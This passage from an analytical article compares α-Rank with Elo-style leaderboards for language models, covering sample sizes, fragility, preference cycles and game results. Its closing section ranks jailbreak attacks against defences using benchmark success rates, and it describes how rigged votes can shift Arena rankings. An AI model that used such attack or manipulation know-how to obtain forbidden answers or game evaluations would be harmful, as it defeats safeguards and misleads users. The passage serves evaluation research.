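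Marris and colleagues tested a larger set of near-copies by drawing many mixed strategies from a variant of rock-paper-scissors and rating them all. By average payoff, Rock ranked first when the sample was even, but Scissors ranked first when most of the sample resembled Paper. Changing the sample could put any of the three first. The researchers' own method, deviation ratings, always rated the three equally.

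α-Rank has a further difficulty because it scores a model by its share. Even if two copies of Rock had together kept exactly a third, each would have had only a sixth and so would have ranked below Paper. Liu and colleagues observed the difference between shares and ratings in their equilibrium method, where copied prompts kept the same ratings as the originals but tended to receive less of the probability. A share measures how much of the population uses this particular copy, which is not a good measure of quality if the number of copies is arbitrary.

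### One close result can decide everything

If C's win rate against A in the original four-model example falls from 55% to 49%, A becomes the Condorcet winner because it now beats every other model, though it beats C only narrowly. A's α-Rank share at very large α jumps from one third to 100%. With D's score fixed at zero, A's Elo-style score rises by about 12 points and C's falls by about 11, but the order stays A-B-C-D.

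The jump happens at exactly 50%, so the ranking depends on distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even contest. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of games. A pair must play about 9,600 games to reduce that margin to one percentage point, compared with about 380 to reduce it to five points, the gap between 55% and 50%. A test based on 9,600 games would detect a true 51% win rate only half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 19,600 games.

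Language-model arenas have far fewer votes per pair. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses public Arena data with about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. If those votes were spread evenly, each of the 8,256 pairs would have about 206. The margin of error for each pair's win rate would be nearly seven percentage points, so a win rate between about 43% and 57% would leave it unclear which model voters prefer. Many pairs near the top of a leaderboard fall in that range.

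If A's true win rate against C is 51% and each pair plays 1,000 games, C has about a 26% chance of coming out ahead in the sample. α-Rank would then report a three-way tie instead of a single winner. The shares would again be exactly 33.3% each, so the error would not look like noise.

### How many games does α-Rank need?

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many games α-Rank needs when win rates are only estimates. At infinite α, the ranking is exactly right if every arrow in the response graph points the right way. They prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of games for each combination of strategies exceeds

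8 × M² × log(2SK/δ) / Δ²

Here payoffs lie between −M and M, S is the number of combinations, K is the number of players, and Δ is the smallest payoff difference that an arrow depends on. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the number of games.

They also give a bound for Elo. It guarantees that each model's total predicted wins are close to what they would be with unlimited data, so the order is safe once the error is less than half the smallest gap between two totals. Applied to the four models, with 95% confidence, the two bounds require the following numbers of games per match-up:

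| | C beats A 55% of the time | C beats A 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| α-Rank at infinite α | 5,700 | 143,000 |
| Elo order | 18,500 | 7,200 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and smaller samples will often be enough. After the change, α-Rank needs 25 times as many games, because its smallest difference is now one point instead of five. Elo needs fewer than half as many as before, because C has fallen further behind B in total wins. α-Rank is fragile when two models are nearly level head to head, which can happen without the near tie in overall results that makes the Elo order fragile, and vice versa.

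The bound for finite α is too loose to use. For two players with two strategies each, a population of 50 and α = 1, it requires more than 10⁵⁰ games. Rowland and colleagues therefore also measured how many games were needed by simulating results from known payoff tables. Reasonably accurate shares required on the order of 1,000 games per combination, both for ten football-playing agents and for three-player Kuhn poker, and fewer at lower α.

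An evaluator can save games by choosing match-ups adaptively. One algorithm keeps a list of undecided arrows, plays games only for those, and removes an arrow when the confidence intervals of the two payoffs no longer overlap. A relaxed version, which tolerates a small overlap, needed roughly a tenth as many games in random test games and still made few errors. Using symmetry, by counting each result for both sides of the match, can help even more. In one small example, it reduced the number of games needed from 244 to 20.

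Close pairs are a problem for this method too. If two payoffs are exactly equal, no adaptive method is certain to stop. In the football test, which involved 900 separate comparisons, the strictest versions used all 100,000 games they were allowed. They used most of them on a few hard pairs and left many other arrows wrong, so demanding more certainty about each arrow produced a worse graph overall.

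Rowland and colleagues also show how to put an error bar on an α-Rank share. In a Markov chain, a model's share is one divided by the average time the population takes to return to it. The algorithm finds the directions of the undecided arrows that minimise and maximise this time, which give the model's largest and smallest possible shares. In the four-model example, if only the arrow between A and C is undecided, A's share could be anything from one third to one, while B's and C's could be anything from zero to one third. An α-Rank leaderboard that showed these ranges would be much less misleading than one that showed a single share for each model.

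In the football test, ranking errors fell for both Elo and α-Rank as games accumulated. The poker results varied more from run to run. The researchers suspect this was because more of the poker payoffs were nearly equal.

### What does a lower α buy?

Lowering α makes the jump at 50% gradual. With 50 individuals, A's share changes as follows when C's win rate against A falls:

| α | C beats A 55% of the time | C beats A 49% of the time |
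|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 43% |
| 1 | 33% | 84% |
| 10 | 33% | 100% |

At α = 0.1 the response is about as mild as Elo's. But α-Rank at this setting also gives the Elo order, A-B-C-D, in both cases, and results against D affect it again. Lowering α far enough to remove the sensitivity therefore removes most of the reason for preferring α-Rank, which was to ignore opponents that nobody would field and to show cycles as ties. Intermediate values offer a compromise that depends on the size of the margins, and the data don't determine which value is right. An evaluator who tries several values and reports only one can choose between different winners, as in the example of Bertrand and colleagues.

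### Elo leaderboards can turn on a few votes

Elo-style scores change smoothly with the data, but ranks can change abruptly. A small change in the data can swap the top two models if their scores are nearly equal. Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of votes whose removal would change the top model. They couldn't try every combination, so they used calculus to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two scores. They then removed the most influential votes and recomputed the scores. This confirmed every change they report, though smaller sets might exist.

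| data | judge | votes or games removed | share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
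| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes matter most because an unexpected loss lowers a model's score the most.

Huang and colleagues think that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so wider gaps between neighbouring models could partly explain the difference. The basketball result suggests that a close race at the top is enough to make a ranking fragile, even without language models or careless voters.

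Removing the two most damaging votes is a much harsher test than ordinary sampling error. In Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, random changes to 30 votes hardly altered the overall order in the Chatbot Arena data, whereas 30 chosen reversals had a visible but small effect. Changing the top model took five removals by their search method, or three reversed votes. Requiring the new order to be clear even after allowing for confidence intervalsaised the number of changes needed about thirteenfold on average. Much of the fragility therefore comes from ranking one model above another when the data cannot separate their scores, and a leaderboard can reduce it by reporting ties. Some fragility would remain, because Huang and colleagues also found cases in which a model lost its sole first place in a ranking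 based on confidence intervals after a few votes were removed.

Removing a whole model has a larger effect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its matches, 6.2% of the total. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by ten places, and five of the top ten places went to different models. A model can be removed in practice when its developer retires it. If log-odds were additive and every pair had unlimited data, removing a model would leave the order of the others unchanged, so these changes must come from noise, departures from additivity, or both. α-Rank at large α is unaffected by the removal of a model outside the top cycle, but removing a member of the cycle can change the result greatly. Without C, A would go from a third of the distribution to all of it.

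A Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the models' scores together, so a vote on a match between two models can shift the score of a third. Dishonest voters can exploit this. Min and colleagues simulated such manipulation by adding rigged votes to the historical Arena votes, and found that hundreds of them could raise a target model's rank. Voting only on matches that involved the target was far less efficient, because each model appears in only about 1% of battles. The defences they tried did not fully solve the problem.

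α-Rank at large α closes off this indirect route, because a vote matters only if it reverses the majority in its own pair. That does not make it harder to manipulate. Suppose A leads C by 102 votes to 98. Reversing three votes puts C ahead and, in the four-model example, takes A from the whole distribution to a third of it. The same three votes lower A's Elo-style score by about three points. An attacker would need to target the right pair, but a public table of results shows which pairs are close.

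### Missing pairs and many players

Unlike an Elo-style score, α-Rank cannot compare two models through shared opponents. It needs a payoff for every pair, so an evaluator must play the missing match-ups or estimate their results. For two-player games with wins and losses, Rowland and colleagues made a preliminary test of collaborative filtering, which estimates the missing entries in a table from patterns in the rest. Using Bradley-Terry instead would push the estimates towards an additive table and could hide the cycles that α-Rank is meant to show. Methods that give each competitor several numbers suit α-Rank better in principle, but they need more data.

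Computing α-Rank from a single win-rate matrix is cheap, because 129 models give only 129 states. The cost rises steeply when the players have separate roles, since each state then specifies a strategy for every player. With N players and k strategies each, there are k^N states:

| players | strategies each | states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion |
| 25 | 2 | 33.6 million |

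Omidshafiei and colleagues call the method tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of states. In *αᵅ-Rank*, Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020) object that the natural input is a list of N × k strategies, and that the running time is exponential in the number of players relative to the size of that list. Both statements are correct because they define the input differently. In practice the objection matters more, because someone has to run the games that fill the payoff table. At 1,000 games per combination of strategies, 25 players with two strategies each would require more than 33 billion games.

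Yang and colleagues also conjecture that finding the top-ranked combination is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. They reason that checking a proposed answer seems to require solving the whole problem. This does not prove the conjecture, because a proof would have to show that every problem in NP can be translated into this one.

Standard methods for computing the stationary distribution store every possible transition. Each state has N(k − 1) transitions to other states and one to itself, so the table for 25 players with two strategies each has about 870 million entries. Yang and colleagues use random samples of the transitions instead. They also start with a small set of strategies and add others only when they improve a player's payoff. On random matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, their method was about 1,000 times faster, and they applied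 it to problems with up to about 33 million states. In the worst case it needs a similar amount of computation to standard methods, so the speedup depends on good answers using only a small part of the strategy space.

These drawbacks are no reason to prefer Elo in games where it can't be used. Elo is defined for two-player contests, so Rowland and colleagues could compare it with α-Rank on football but not on three-player poker.

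### What the shares leave out

A leaderboard usually ranks every entrant, but α-Rank at large α orders only the survivors. Omidshafiei and colleagues present this as a benefit, because the method "filters out transient agents". If a list of 100 models has a Condorcet winner, the other 99 tie at zero, as the weaker AlphaGo versions did. That suits a reader who wants only the winner, but the developer of one of the other 99 models cannot tell from the ranking whether the next version has improved.

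A finite α keeps an order among the other models, but their shares soon become too small to use. For the original four models at α = 10, D's share is below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is smaller than a computer's ordinary rounding error. It is more practical to remove the survivors, rank the remaining models, and repeat. If no pair is exactly level, this sorts the models into tiers, and each model beats every model in the tiers below. The original four would form two tiers, with A, B and C above D. Reversing a single arrow between distant tiers can merge them and all the tiers between, so this approach is as sensitive to close results as the rest of the method.

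The shares also say little about individual matches. If payoff differences are additive and α is moderate, the formula for their ratio can be inverted:

d = log(X's share / Y's share) / ((m − 1)α)

For the four-model shares at α = 0.1, this method predicts that A beats C 52% of the time and D 73% of the time. The true figures are 45% and 90%, so the method makes the same kinds of error as Elo. At large α, the shares can't be used to predict win rates at all, because a model with no share could lose 51% of its games to the winner or all of them. Someone who uses α-Rank to choose models therefore also needs the win-rate matrix to predict how a particular match will go.

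## How often do language models form cycles?

Cycles between whole models are rare once there are enough results, and those that remain mostly involve models of nearly equal strength. But when a language model judges three answers to the same prompt, it may contradict itself 4% of the time or more than 20% of the time, depending on the model. Researchers have found departures from additivity, which don't require a cycle, almost everywhere they have looked.

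Counting cycles of three is easy if every pair has met and no pair is exactly level. A trio without a cycle has exactly one member that beats the other two, so subtracting those trios from the total leaves the cycles:

cycles of three = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over all models of w(w − 1)/2

Here n is the number of models and w is the number of opponents that a model beats. In the four-model example, A, B and C each beat two opponents and D beats none, so the formula gives 4 − 3 = 1 cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced to check how consistent a judge is. If coin flips decided every match, a quarter of trios would form cycles, as with the three identical models earlier, so 25% is a useful baseline for measured rates.

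### Human votes and near-copies

The largest study of human votes, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), tests additivity and does not count cycles. It uses 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, to test whether Bradley-Terry scores fit votes between related models as well as they fit votes between unrelated models. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 non-tied votes between them, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%.

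To measure this effect, the researchers added a multiplier to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of X beating Y = k × (X's score − Y's score)

For unrelated models k is 1. A higher k means that votes are more decisive than the scores imply. The researchers repeated the test on a smaller set of votes on newer models from 2025:

| relation | k, main data | 95% interval | k, 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|
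| versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

When k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. These estimates exclude ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the main figures fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, because related models also tie more often.

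One explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and quirks. Suppose a voter's impression of each answer includes a random error. If the errors for two related models are correlated, the shared part cancels when the voter compares them, leaving only their few real differences. If errors are uncorrelated for unrelated models and have correlation ρ for related ones, then k is roughly 1/√(1 − ρ), so a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. Consistent with this, votes were more decisive between models whose answers used similar wording. But we can't tell from the votes whether the similarity has its effect within each comparison or reflects voters who prefer different model families.

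This kind of departure cannot create a cycle, because as long as k is positive, the model with the higher score is the favourite in every pair and only the margin changes. It also has little effect on the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old one. Models moved by 2.2 Elo points on average, and no two models from the same family swapped places.

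The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. Plain scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate such a win rate to within three percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents still had an error of 2.5 points no matter how many votes there were, because the scores were biased.

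For unrelated models, additivity held up well on average. Comparing each pair's direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by shared opponents gave a slope of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. Individual pairs varied more than independent votes would, with 1.71 times the expected variance in the main data and 1.13 times in the 2025 data. Cycles could contribute to that excess, but so could changes in the models or the voters over time.

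Bakshi and colleagues also tested a model that gives each competitor several numbers, so it can represent cycles. They scored forecasts with the same kind of penalty that Tang and colleagues used, with ties as a third possible outcome. Plain Bradley-Terry had a penalty of about 1.05 per vote. The flexible models they tried, including this one, lowered it by at most 0.0002 on held-out votes, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of language models that were not compared in the training votes. Tang and colleagues had also found that such models barely improve on single scores for Arena votes.

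The result makes large, widespread cycles in Arena votes very unlikely, but it provides little evidence about cycles with narrow margins. Predicting 50% for a pair whose true win rate is 52% adds only 0.0008 to the penalty for each decisive vote. If three leading models formed a cycle in which each beat the next 52% of the time, the average penalty over 129 models would therefore hardly change, but α-Rank's output would.

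### Small cycles below a clear winner

Some smaller sets of human preferences do contain cycles. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, developed a method for finding the best model cheaply. It works only if there is a Condorcet winner, so they checked seven datasets for one. They also checked weaker and stronger forms of regularity:

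| dataset | Condorcet winner | transitive | head-to-head results match the order by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | yes | yes | no |
| Arena, search | yes | yes | no |
| Arena, vision | yes | no | no |
| Arena, text-to-image | yes | no | no |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | yes | no | no |
| TigerLab, text-to-video | yes | no | no |
| TigerLab, text-to-image | yes | yes | yes |

All seven datasets have a Condorcet winner. If coin flips decided every pair among eight models, there would be one only 6% of the time. Four of the seven datasets are still not transitive. In the vision data, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beats all three.

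The last column shows how often an Elo-style order contradicts a direct result. In six datasets, at least one model beats another that has an equal or better average. This happens even in the text data, which have no cycle, where DeepSeek R1 beats DeepSeek V3 without having a better average. Strong transitivity, the strictest of the three grades described earlier, fails in all seven datasets. Bradley-Terry implies strong transitivity, so none of these tables is exactly additive. Sampling error or the near-copy effect could cause some of those failures.

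Cycles can be slight, as in the text-to-image data. The leading model beats each of the other seven at least 60% of the time. The next three by average win rate form the only cycle in the table. The second beats the third 52% of the time, the third beats the fourth 52% of the time, and the fourth beats the second 51% of the time. Distinguishing even the 52% win rates from 50% takes about 2,400 votes per pair. With fewer votes, the three models could easily be tied and the cycle due to chance.

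The evidence from the Chatbot Arena conversations and the TigerLab videos is weaker still. Gharat and colleagues kept models there if every pair had at least one comparison, so some win rates may rest on very few votes. Exact ties are more likely with few votes, and a tie can break their definition of transitivity without creating a cycle.

Elo-style scores and α-Rank would rank the same model first in the text-to-image data, because that model has the best average and is also the Condorcet winner. At large α, α-Rank would not show the cycle, since every model in the cycle would have a share of zero. The same is true of the vision data.

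### Werewolf and poker

Games have clear outcomes, so their results don't depend on whether a voter or judge is consistent. Language models play each other on a platform called Kaggle Game Arena. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for chess, poker and Werewolf with models available in February 2026.

Werewolf is a game of hidden roles for eight players. Two are Werewolves, who secretly choose a victim each night. The other six try to identify them through discussion and vote one player out each day. Among the six, the Seer can learn another player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect someone. One model beats another in a game if its team wins and the other's loses.

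Over 31,472 games among eight models, the table of majority wins contained no cycle. Gemini 3 Pro beat all seven others, Gemini 3 Flash beat six, and so on down to GPT-5 mini, which beat none. The formula for counting cycles gives 56 − (21 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1) = 0.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then tested how much this depended on the number of games. They drew 1,000 random samples of 31,472 games from the original set, allowing repeats, and found an average of 0.047 cycles per sample. In samples of 1,000 games, the average rose to 2.048. Anyone who stopped after 1,000 games would probably have reported a cycle, even though the full data contain none. A cycle was most likely to appear just below the top, where Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were two Elo points apart.

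Elo, Copeland's method, Ranked Pairs and an equilibrium rating all put the eight models in the same order. Without cycles or ties, Copeland's method and Ranked Pairs must both produce the one order that fits every result. Elo could have produced a different order, since it can misplace a narrow Condorcet winner.

The equilibrium rating comes from Liu and colleagues' work on ratings that ignore copies. It uses the three-player game described earlier, in which two players choose models and the third tries to separate them. Here the third player chooses a role, such as Seer or Werewolf, instead of a task. If two models win 60% and 50% of their games as Seer, but 55% and 54% as Villager, the third player does better to choose Seer because the gap is larger. Random error can make a role look more revealing than it is, so the method replaces each comparison of win rates with the probability that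 one model is really better, given the uncertainty in both rates.

The solution is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of the players' choices. A hypothetical referee draws one combination at random and tells each player only their own part, and no player can gain by ignoring the instruction. Many distributions may qualify, so the method selects the most even one. A model's rating is its average payoff against the opponents and roles drawn from that distribution. No rating should be above zero, because no player can gain by always choosing the same model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.10%, within the margin of error of zero, and GPT-5 mini scored −6.78%.

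This rating was designed to handle unequal roles and does not test for cycles. It averages each model's win rate in each role over all opponents, so its ranking within a single role cannot contain a cycle, whatever the head-to-head results were. The evidence that Werewolf has no cycle comes from the table of majority wins.

Ten models played one-on-one Texas hold 'em poker, with 20,000 hands for each pair. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the players' positions swapped. GPT-5.2 was the Condorcet winner and won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, but it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65% of their matches and Gemini 3 Flash in 55%.

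These upsets alone do not make a cycle. GPT-5 mini lost to the other seven models, so it belongs to a cycle if any of those seven lost to a Gemini model. GPT-5.2 and o3 did not, which leaves Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4 is a candidate because it had a winning record against only three opponents, one of which was GPT-5 mini. Unless the other two were both Gemini models, at least one Gemini model beat or drew with it.

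The poker results also depend on how a win is defined. The official ranking uses the average amount won per hand. By that measure, Grok 4 finished third, despite losing or drawing most of its pairings, because it won heavily against weak opponents. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first, and Gemini 3 Pro folded to 44% of such raises, which probably explains why GPT-5 mini beat it so often. Those folds would bring GPT-5 mini many small wins, but other opponents could easily take back the gains in a few large pots.

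### When several games vote

Pooling different tests can create a cycle even if each test produces a clear order, just as pooling voters can. Game Arena's results allow a small check of this. Eight models played all three games, and each game can act as a voter that ranks them. The table shows each model's place among the eight, using the official measure for each game, and the number of opponents that it beats in at least two of the three:

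| model | chess | Werewolf | poker | opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

There is no cycle, although the rankings differ a good deal between games. Chess and Werewolf put the top three models in the same order, so that order has a majority over poker's. The result depends heavily on which games are included. If a second card game with the same order as poker were added, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 would tie at two games each. With only three games, the absence of a cycle is also weak evidence about whether a larger set of tests would produce one.

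### Language models as judges

Many benchmarks use a language model to choose the better of two answers. A common shortcut is to compare every model with one fixed baseline. AlpacaEval, for example, ranks models by their win rate against GPT-4-Turbo. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by having GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair among 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. It judged each pair of answers twice in each order.

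None of the 1,140 possible trios of models formed a cycle. When the answers were put in a random order and each pair was judged once, a few cycles appeared, but they were still rare.

Contradictions were more common on individual prompts. Xu and colleagues selected four trios of models, some with large gaps in performance and some with small ones, and measured how often two different judges contradicted themselves:

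| models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed cycles most often in the last trio, where all three models were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates were near the 25% that coin flips would give, and hardly depended on which models were compared. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the order of the answers affected at least one comparison on over 96% of prompts.

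A judge can contradict itself on single prompts without producing a cycle between models. If half of the contradictions favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other half favour the reverse, they cancel when the results are averaged. Three models can also form a cycle when the judge is consistent on every prompt, as the example of prompts as voters showed. How often a judge contradicts itself on single prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether its leaderboard contains a cycle.

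Even without cycles, the choice of baseline changed the ranking. GPT-4o and the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo tied head to head, but GPT-4o had the better win rate against Llama 3 70B (68% to 67%) and GPT-4-Turbo had the better one against Claude 3 Opus (72% to 68%). When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank with every baseline. On average, two baselines gave 61% of models the same rank. Comparing exact ranks exaggerates the problem, since a difference of one percentage point can swap neighbouring models, but a single baseline clearly isn't enough to rank models of similar strength.

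Xu and colleagues recommend an Elo-style score as the remedy. They fitted Bradley-Terry to the complete round robin and compared the result with Chatbot Arena's ranking. With both methods corrected for answer length, the round robin had a rank correlation of 96.4% with Arena, compared with 95.0% for AlpacaEval. A variant that matches a new model mainly against others of similar strength performed almost as well, and it needs about five opponents instead of 19 in a field of 20. This shows that a variety of opponents helps, but the comparison did not include α-Rank or any other method that allows for cycles.

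Showing GPT-4-Turbo each pair of answers in both orders reduced its contradictions by 17% to 44%, compared with using a random order. Some contradictions remained even on prompts where the order of the answers had no effect on any of the three choices, so position bias is only part of the cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased its contradictions. Allowing it to declare ties increased both.

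Later judges also vary widely. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three judges on answers to questions that need long explanations. GPT-4o formed cycles in 4.7% of trios, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 15.3%. All three agreed with human preferences between 68% and 69% of the time, so a judge's accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to its consistency. The cycle rates are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because Jahan and colleagues exclude trios in which one answer has already won both of its comparisons. Such trios can't be cycles, so excluding them raises the rate. A judge that chose at random would form cycles in at least a third of the remaining trios, compared with a quarter of all trios.

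### Noise or a real contradiction?

A judge can avoid cycles and still give different rankings from run to run, or form cycles and give the same ranking every time. Pokharel and colleagues give an extreme example of each. A judge that picks a random order for each run and sticks to it never forms a cycle, but its rankings are worthless. Another judge might produce the same cycles in every run, and so the same final ranking. You can't distinguish stable contradictions from random ones by counting cycles in a single run.

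The researchers asked three small open models to decide which of two homeless households or emergency patients should have priority, then measured how often each model formed cycles and how repeatable its rankings were. On all four datasets, Llama formed the fewest cycles, but Qwen produced the most repeatable rankings. Qwen also formed the most cycles on three of the four.

Pokharel and colleagues also examined how the share of circular trios changes as the list grows. In a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, only items with close scores are easy to confuse, so the number of circular trios grows in proportion to the length of the list, n. The total number of trios grows with n³, so the circular share falls roughly as 1/n². In the real data the share stayed about constant, which they describe as qualitatively different from the Bradley-Terry model.

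That contrast is not good evidence that the cycles are real. The shorter lists were random samples from the longer ones, and a random sample has on average the same share of circular trios as the full list, whatever caused them. Ordinary Bradley-Terry noise would also give a constant share, because adding households from the same population fills in the range of needs instead of extending it.

Repeating the same comparisons is a better test. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) did this with seven open models and four sets of 50 items: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The models saw each pair in both orders and with four wordings, several times each. If a model had one underlying order and added independent random noise, its choices would satisfy strong transitivity. The researchers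 estimated how large the apparent violations should be under that assumption and compared this estimate with the violations they observed.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the observed violations were too large to be chance, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the items fixed. In one runaway-car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Repeating the questions more times would not remove a contradiction like this.

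Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model switches between several orders, each consistent in itself. This would be Condorcet's paradox inside a single model. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which each answer comes from one of several sets of scores, and estimated how many sets were needed:

| model | moral dilemmas | half-lives | city populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
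| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The mixture often predicted hidden choices better than a single set of scores did, but its interpretation is less certain. The method became unreliable with five sets of scores in tests on artificial data. It is also odd that a model would need three orders for city populations, which have only one correct order. Correlated errors could also produce violations, as they may for near-copies in Arena votes, and strong transitivity can fail without a cycle. The study shows that a single order with independent noise wrongly describes many judges. But its items were not language models, so it does not show that a leaderboard built from such judgements would contain cycles.

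### Do cycles gather at middling skill?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, a 2020 paper by Czarnecki and colleagues, argues that the possible strategies in real games form a shape like a spinning top. As Xu and colleagues summarise it, cycles are most common at middling levels of performance and become rarer towards the top and the bottom. This is intuitive, because there are many ways to be fairly good at a game, each with its own weakness, but few ways to play almost perfectly.

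The human preference data loosely fit this picture, since the cycles in the vision and text-to-image data sit below a model that beats all the others. Chance would produce much the same pattern, because models in the middle of a list often have several near-equals, and the direction of a close result is easy to get wrong. Cycles that come from contrasting strengths should have wider margins than cycles that come from chance, and should be more likely to persist as data accumulate. The text-to-image cycle has margins of only one or two points above even, and the Werewolf cycles disappeared as the number of games grew, so both look more like chance.

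If the hypothesis holds for language models, it weakens the case for using α-Rank on a general leaderboard. Cycles would be most common among models in the middle of the list, and at large α the method gives all of those models a share of zero if one competitor beats all the others.

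## How should attacks and defences be ranked?

Attacks are tested only against defences, so a cycle in security testing appears when the order of the defences changes with the attack. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark of methods for getting forbidden answers out of language models, gives an example. On the small open model Vicuna-7b, the attack GPTFUZZER succeeded 7% of the time against the defence Self-Defense and 39% against another defence, Safety-Tuned. Another attack, MultiLingual, succeeded 21% of the time against Self-Defense and 6% against Safety-Tuned.

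The ranking of the attacks also depends on the defence, since GPTFUZZER does better against Safety-Tuned and MultiLingual does better against Self-Defense. An attacker and a defender who each kept switching to the better option would cycle through the four pairings indefinitely. The switching would stop if one attack were better against both defences, because the attacker would keep using it.

Any ranking of such defences depends on an assumption about how attackers choose.

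### What the usual scores assume

Suppose there are two attacks, X and Y, and two defences, P and Q, with these attack success rates:

| | against P | against Q | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Y | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| average | 55% | 30% | |
| highest | 80% | 40% | |

Only X against P succeeds more than half the time, so the table has no cycle of majority wins. But the better choices still form a cycle: Q is the better defence against X, Y is the better attack on Q, P is the better defence against Y, and X is the better attack on P. Each step compares two attacks on the same defence or two defences against the same attack, so the cycle doesn't depend on which success rates are above 50%.

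The average attack success rate ranks X first among the attacks and Q first among the defences. Averaging assumes that attackers pick at random from the tester's list. If the list contained six variants of Y for every X, P and Q would both average 37%, and with seven variants P would move ahead of Q. This is a problem in practice because popular families of attack tend to have many variants.

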